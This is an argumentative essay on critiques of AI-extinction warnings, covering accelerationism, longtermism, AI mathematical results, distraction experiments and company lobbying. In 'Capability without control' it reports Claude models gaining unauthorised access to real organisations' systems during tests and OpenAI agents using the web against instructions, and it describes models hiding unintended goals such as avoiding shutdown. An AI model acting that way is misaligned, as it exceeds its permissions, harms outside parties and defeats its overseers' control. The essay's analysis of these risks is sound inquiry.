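By late 2023 a rival Silicon Valley movement, *effective accelerationism* or "e/acc", was fashionable in the industry. Its supporters want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most restraint. Its leading voice online, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, founder of the start-up Extropic. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen set out a similar outlook in his techno-optimist manifesto in October 2023.

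Accelerationists say that growth obeys the will of the universe, because living things turn usable energy into waste heat and a bigger civilisation does so faster. Torres replied on the podcast that the way the universe behaves does not determine what people ought to do. Andreessen argues that regulation would let the incumbents control the market. Marx pointed out that Andreessen, as a venture capitalist, makes money by funding start-ups that compete with those incumbents.

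Torres called the quarrel between accelerationists and "doomers", who fear an AI catastrophe, a "family dispute". Both sides want to build AGI, merge with machines and fill space with an enormous civilisation. They disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone and whether the state should step in to prevent it. On a map five feet wide, Torres said, the two would sit an inch apart, with AI ethicists such as Gebru three feet away. Marx agreed and gave examples of the shared dream of endless growth, such as Jeff Bezos's wish for a trillion people living in space. Bezos presents the alternative as "stasis and rationing" on Earth.

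In *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) goes further and argues that many tech leaders would see the replacement of humans by digital beings as progress. Sam Altman's 2017 essay about merging with machines is some evidence for this. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres says that Altman's "good case" for AI would also end the human species.

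The map works for people's visions of the distant future but poorly for their views on what to do next. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Torres, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres close to Yudkowsky and far from Andreessen on policy.

Like Marx, accelerationists question the motives of people who warn about AI. An essay on the website of Andreessen's firm, a16z, calls the alarm a "moral panic" and suggests that universities, think tanks and activist groups pay some of the people who spread it. Marx thinks the money comes from the tech industry.

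### Do the prophets of doom ignore climate change?

In his September 2026 essay, Marx wrote that many "prophets of AI doom" do not believe climate change is "much of a threat at all". As evidence, he links to an *Aeon* essay by Torres about longtermism. Torres's clearest example elsewhere is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk. *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021) quotes him as saying that climate change "is not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario".

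That sentence depends heavily on the meaning of "existential." A disaster could kill a billion people without being existential in Bostrom's sense if the survivors could rebuild, so someone can agree with Tallinn and still think climate change is dreadful.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord quantified this ranking, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. These are rough personal judgements, and Ord warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low, but his estimate for AI is still a hundred times higher. Yet even a 1 in 1,000 chance of everyone dying is frightening, and Brennan remarks that a longtermist who knew of no greater danger ought to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. MacAskill treats clean-energy research as a benchmark for judging other ways of helping the future. Marx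 himself had quoted MacAskill's wish to see Shell out of business, which suggests that MacAskill does worry about the climate.

Torres's better objection is that longtermists may have the science wrong. MacAskill suggested that farming could survive even 15 degrees of warming in most places. Torres sent the passage to Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, who called the claim "complete nonsense" and said that 3 degrees would already cause major problems for agriculture. Freethought Blogs' *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022) reproduces the exchange. If longtermists underestimate the damage this badly, Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too low.

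Brennan goes too far in claiming that the whole disagreement is about such facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". To a longtermist, a catastrophe that kills everyone is vastly worse than one that kills half of humanity, because only the first destroys the entire future. Someone who counts only the people alive now would say it is about twice as bad. Longtermism therefore does make climate change a lower priority, as Torres complains, but Marx is wrong to suggest that it stops being a priority at all.

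### A danger within ten years

Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, begins with the warning that "we might just have 10 years left". Concern about a threat that close does not depend on longtermism. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% implies over 800 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Even if his figure is a hundred times too high, the expected toll is over 8 million, nearly all of them people already alive.

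Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made this case in 2023 using standard government cost-benefit analysis. Lowering the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 330,000 American lives in expectation. US agencies typically value a life at $10 million or more when they write safety rules, so that reduction would be worth over $3 trillion to Americans alone.

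Longtermism still affects how long people should be willing to wait for AI's benefits. Around 60 million people die every year, so anyone who considers only people alive today, and believes that AI will soon cure most diseases, has a reason to accept some danger to get the cures sooner. For a longtermist, a delay of several decades matters very little compared with the loss of the whole future. Longtermism probably also explains why some philosophers and donors took the danger seriously years before any chatbot gave cause for concern.

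But the warnings of AI doom could be right even if longtermism is wrong, and Marx doesn't always criticize them by attacking longtermism. His 2024 article on Geoffrey Hinton never mentions it. Marx instead cites ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s whose users credited it with an understanding it did not have, and suggests that Hinton is making the same mistake about modern AI. This argument is about what AI can do, so whether it is right doesn't depend on longtermism.

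## Objections and the evidence on each disputed point

### A quarrel on the left

Some of Marx's opponents share his politics. In September 2026 the American socialist magazine *Jacobin* published both sides of the argument. On the 16th the British writer Richard Seymour made much the same argument as Marx in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). On the 17th Leigh Phillips answered such critics in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), quoting a post on X in which Seymour had called the risk "100 percent bullshit".

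Seymour's essay is more careful than the post. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere and concentrates on the word "goal". The usual fear is that training will give a system a goal nobody intended, such as not being switched off, and that the system will then hide this goal and gather resources to achieve it. Seymour replies that a language model is a fixed function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may talk as if it had goals because this lets them predict its behaviour, but in Seymour's view a way of talking can't cause anything, let alone produce further goals.

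The danger does not depend on an inner life, which weakens this objection. A thermostat has no inner life, but it will still overheat a house if it is wired backwards. A system that reliably behaves as if it had a bad goal, including by taking steps nobody asked for, would do the same harm whether or not the goal is real. Researchers can test for that behaviour without settling what a goal is.

Phillips concedes to the sceptics that cryptocurrency and the metaverse came to little, as did earlier scares about overpopulation and the Large Hadron Collider. Phillips also lists the Y2K bug, a poor example because programmers spent years fixing it. But Phillips uses the story of the boy who cried wolf to point out that a real danger can follow false alarms. False alarms are a reason to check the next one carefully, and Phillips thinks the summer's break-ins by AI agents justify checking this one.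 Phillips's remedy is union power combined with state regulation, which an AI company would be unlikely to propose.

A third position does not depend on how likely extinction is. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the companies' warnings against them and asks why anyone gives ruthless private firms such power over the future. According to Seymour, the companies usually answer that less scrupulous people would build the technology if they did not. That may excuse one company for carrying on, but it is also a good argument for a law that stops all of them at once, which Sanders and Casar proposed.

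### How capable AI has become

Marx had argued about AI's abilities with the journalist Casey Newton in December 2024. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, Newton divided critics into those who think AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and put himself in the second group. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and accused the first group of "staring at the floor" of what AI could do while engineers kept raising the ceiling. His best example was the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had published questions that OpenAI's early models got wrong but GPT-4 got all right. Marcus told Newton that companies often train new models on the published examples, and that the models still get slight variations wrong.

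Marx replied in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* that Newton had misdescribed the sceptics, since AI "can both suck and be dangerous". He pointed out that Newton regretted keeping an open mind about cryptocurrency. Marx called artificial general intelligence "little more than a sci-fi dream" and saw "little reason to believe generative AI is going to exponentially improve indefinitely".

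He was right that a bad product can do serious harm. But AI only has to improve for long enough, not indefinitely, to become dangerous, and it has improved a great deal since that exchange.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), called it one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, such as finding the best way to split a network in two, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, assuming that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Aaronson, whose wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, wrote that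 hardly any human yet understood the new proofs. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the AI proof hurried to publish a milestone result of their own first.

Six weeks later the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a broader form of a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, takes the phrase "stochastic parrot" from a 2021 paper, which used it for a program that strings words together without understanding them.

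These results make Marx's claim about the models' capabilities outdated. No dataset contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a chatbot to look up. Someone can still deny that the models understand mathematics as people do, but it is no longer reasonable to call them "autocomplete" and conclude that their abilities are slight.

Mathematics does suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check the answer. AI has also progressed on messier work, but less evenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) finished 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

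Some AI hype still deserves criticism. In *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026), Branko Marcetic argues that exaggeration has encouraged armies and hospitals to use AI before it is ready, and that people who don't know the technology tend to accept its mistakes. A model can prove a famous theorem and still be a bad choice for a hospital ward, but that is a much smaller claim than Marx's.

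In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even conservative computer scientists would have said to start panicking when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites together, and when AI solved famous mathematical problems. He has no patience with people who have seen these things happen and keep asking for a new test. Marx's forecast that the danger will never arrive needs a test of this kind, because without one no result could count against it.

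### Capability without control

A system can prove theorems and still follow instructions, so critics of AI need evidence of models overstepping their instructions to show that AI might escape human control. By the autumn of 2026, they had some evidence of this kind.

The UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its publicly released models were off.

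Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

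The notes to *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (26 November 2026), an episode of Marx's podcast Tech Won't Save Us with the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, instead attribute such stories to "poor systems management". That fits the four Claude incidents fairly well, because a person had left the connection open and a model acting as if it were in a simulation could have treated a real server as part of the exercise. It fits the British test less well, because the connection was intentional. It also doesn't account for OpenAI's agents, which, as Phillips notes, had explicit instructions not to use the web.

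People who fear losing control of AI also mostly expect it to happen at a badly managed company, so bad management is part of their concern rather than an alternative to it.

The best outside judgement of the danger comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates what advanced AI systems can do. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They called the report "far from adequate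 for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

Marx could cite METR's verdict against anyone who thinks the July models were about to kill everybody. But METR's reason should worry him, since a model kept safe by its weakness will become less safe as it improves, unless the safeguards improve too. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. This time METR had much fuller access to Anthropic's data, and it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

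This evidence doesn't justify Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. A test in which a model breaks into a server falls far short of showing that it could defeat every attempt to stop it. Still, the evidence makes it much harder to defend the claim that models will never be able to do that than the claim that they can't do it yet.

### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

The best experimental evidence on the distraction claim goes against it. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

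Some participants read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Later rounds also asked how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

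The frightening headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not reliably fall, and in the first study it rose slightly. Participants thought present harms were more likely than extinction, regardless of what they had read.

One result gave Marx's argument weak support. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third study, which was larger, found no such drop.

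The experiments show that a reader can worry about two things at once, but they can't show the same of a parliamentary committee with limited hours or a newspaper with one technology reporter. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas Marx complained about weeks of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on treating AI as human, accepts the finding about individuals but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

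*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, splits the claim into three parts that are easier to test. A critic has to show that some harmful effect occurred, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it drew attention from present harms. According to the paper, such talk could distract people if it were very abstract and openly played down what AI does now. Marx himself draws this distinction in his reply to Newton. He credits Newton with not telling people to ignore present problems, and says that some advocates of AI safety, including Hinton, have tended to do so.

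The evidence that extinction warnings distract lawmakers is only circumstantial. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing of the September warnings suspicious because they came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But that opposition grew during three years of extinction warnings, starting with the public statement of May 2023, and New York still passed its moratorium on data centres and Texas still paused its permits. Both might have acted sooner if politicians had heard less about superintelligence, but nobody has shown this, and the burden of proof is on those who make the distraction claim.

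### Who gains from the warnings

Marx can point to what the companies do in private. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI had told officials that GPT-3, its best-known model before ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. A company that publicly describes its technology as a threat to humanity while telling regulators it is low-risk gets publicity from the warnings and avoids the compliance work that stricter rules would require.

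Anthropic's critics could also point to the company's own proposal for a federal law. In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require the people who evaluate AI models to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

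Lobbying of this kind supports Marx's suspicion, but it also suggests that the warnings create problems for the companies. If talk of extinction only brought in money, they would not need to put so much effort into softening the laws it leads to. Investors did not clearly welcome the warnings either. Altman, Amodei and Musk all urged a slowdown in September, and Lennard notes that AI stocks fell in the same days. A few days of share prices prove little, but the fall seems inconsistent with the claim in Marx's *Zeteo* subtitle that such stories "impress potential investors".

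The companies often promote AI's progress and warn of its dangers at the same time. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI described over the Labor Day weekend how AI was speeding up its research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that this progress was creating new dangers and called for mandatory safety rules. Investors could read the two statements as advertising, while regulators could read them as an admission that the work is dangerous.

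Then on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. A delay is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated that this one would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Either a company that sincerely feared its product or one that mainly wanted to look responsible might begin with a step this small.

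The rise in both AI investment and talk of extinction after 2022 also may not support the benefit claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the money and the rush of development then made more people afraid.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening politicians into passing rules that would hurt start-ups. Marx thinks such warnings serve the AI industry, whereas Sacks sees them as an attack on most of it. Both could be partly right, since a rule that a rich company can afford to follow may ruin a small one. The two men start by asking who gains from the warnings, but Marx wants much stricter rules and Sacks wants fewer.

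An executive's business interest in warning about AI doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, because the warning is good for business, then the warning isn't evidence either way. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 5% before hearing it should still put it at 5% afterwards. Marx treats the executive's interest as a reason to lower that estimate to zero, but it is only a reason to base the estimate on other evidence.

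Some of the people who warn about AI have no AI product to sell, including Hinton, Bengio and Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on the problem for more than two decades. On 4 September, before Coxon resigned, he discussed the summer's hacks on Crooked Media's *Why The Tech World Is Spooked About AI* (2026). When Marx wrote for *Zeteo* later that month, the site paired his essay with one by Soares arguing that the threat is real. Soares had a book to promote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as did Marx.

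### Why exposing hype may not help

Some critics of the industry think Marx's side spends too much effort countering exaggeration. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define hype as a promise that AI can do something it can't, so calling something hype is a technical claim. They think most of the harm would remain even if all such promises disappeared.

Their clearest example is the US State Department's use of AI to search social media for foreign students whose visas it might cancel. The software will certainly flag the wrong people. But if the aim is to frighten students into silence, those mistakes help, because any student could be flagged. Criticizing the software's accuracy would not address that aim.

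Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about wages. Marx expects AI to make jobs worse more often than it abolishes them, and they explain how that could happen even with mediocre software. An employer can use a machine that is worse than the worker, as long as it is cheap enough to make the threat of replacement believable, much as cheap furniture took over the market despite being less durable than what it replaced. Programmers hear a threat when an executive says that AI will replace them, even if investors may hear a sales pitch.

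In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue that hype matters because it helps the industry gather power and resources and spread AI everywhere before the public has any say. They say teaching people to spot false claims won't undo that, so they recommend organised resistance that undermines the standing of those who spread the hype and builds support for other uses of the technology.

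Marx already does much of this when he appears with data-centre organisers. The criticism applies more to his essays on chatbots, where he bases a political argument on a technical claim that keeps getting weaker. A union fighting for its members' wages would be unwise to rest its case on AI continuing to do their jobs badly.

Blix and Glimmer look for the powerful people whose purposes AI serves, and they take it as obvious that language models can't plot or scheme. But if a model did something that served nobody's purposes, including its owner's, finding out who profits would not explain what went wrong.
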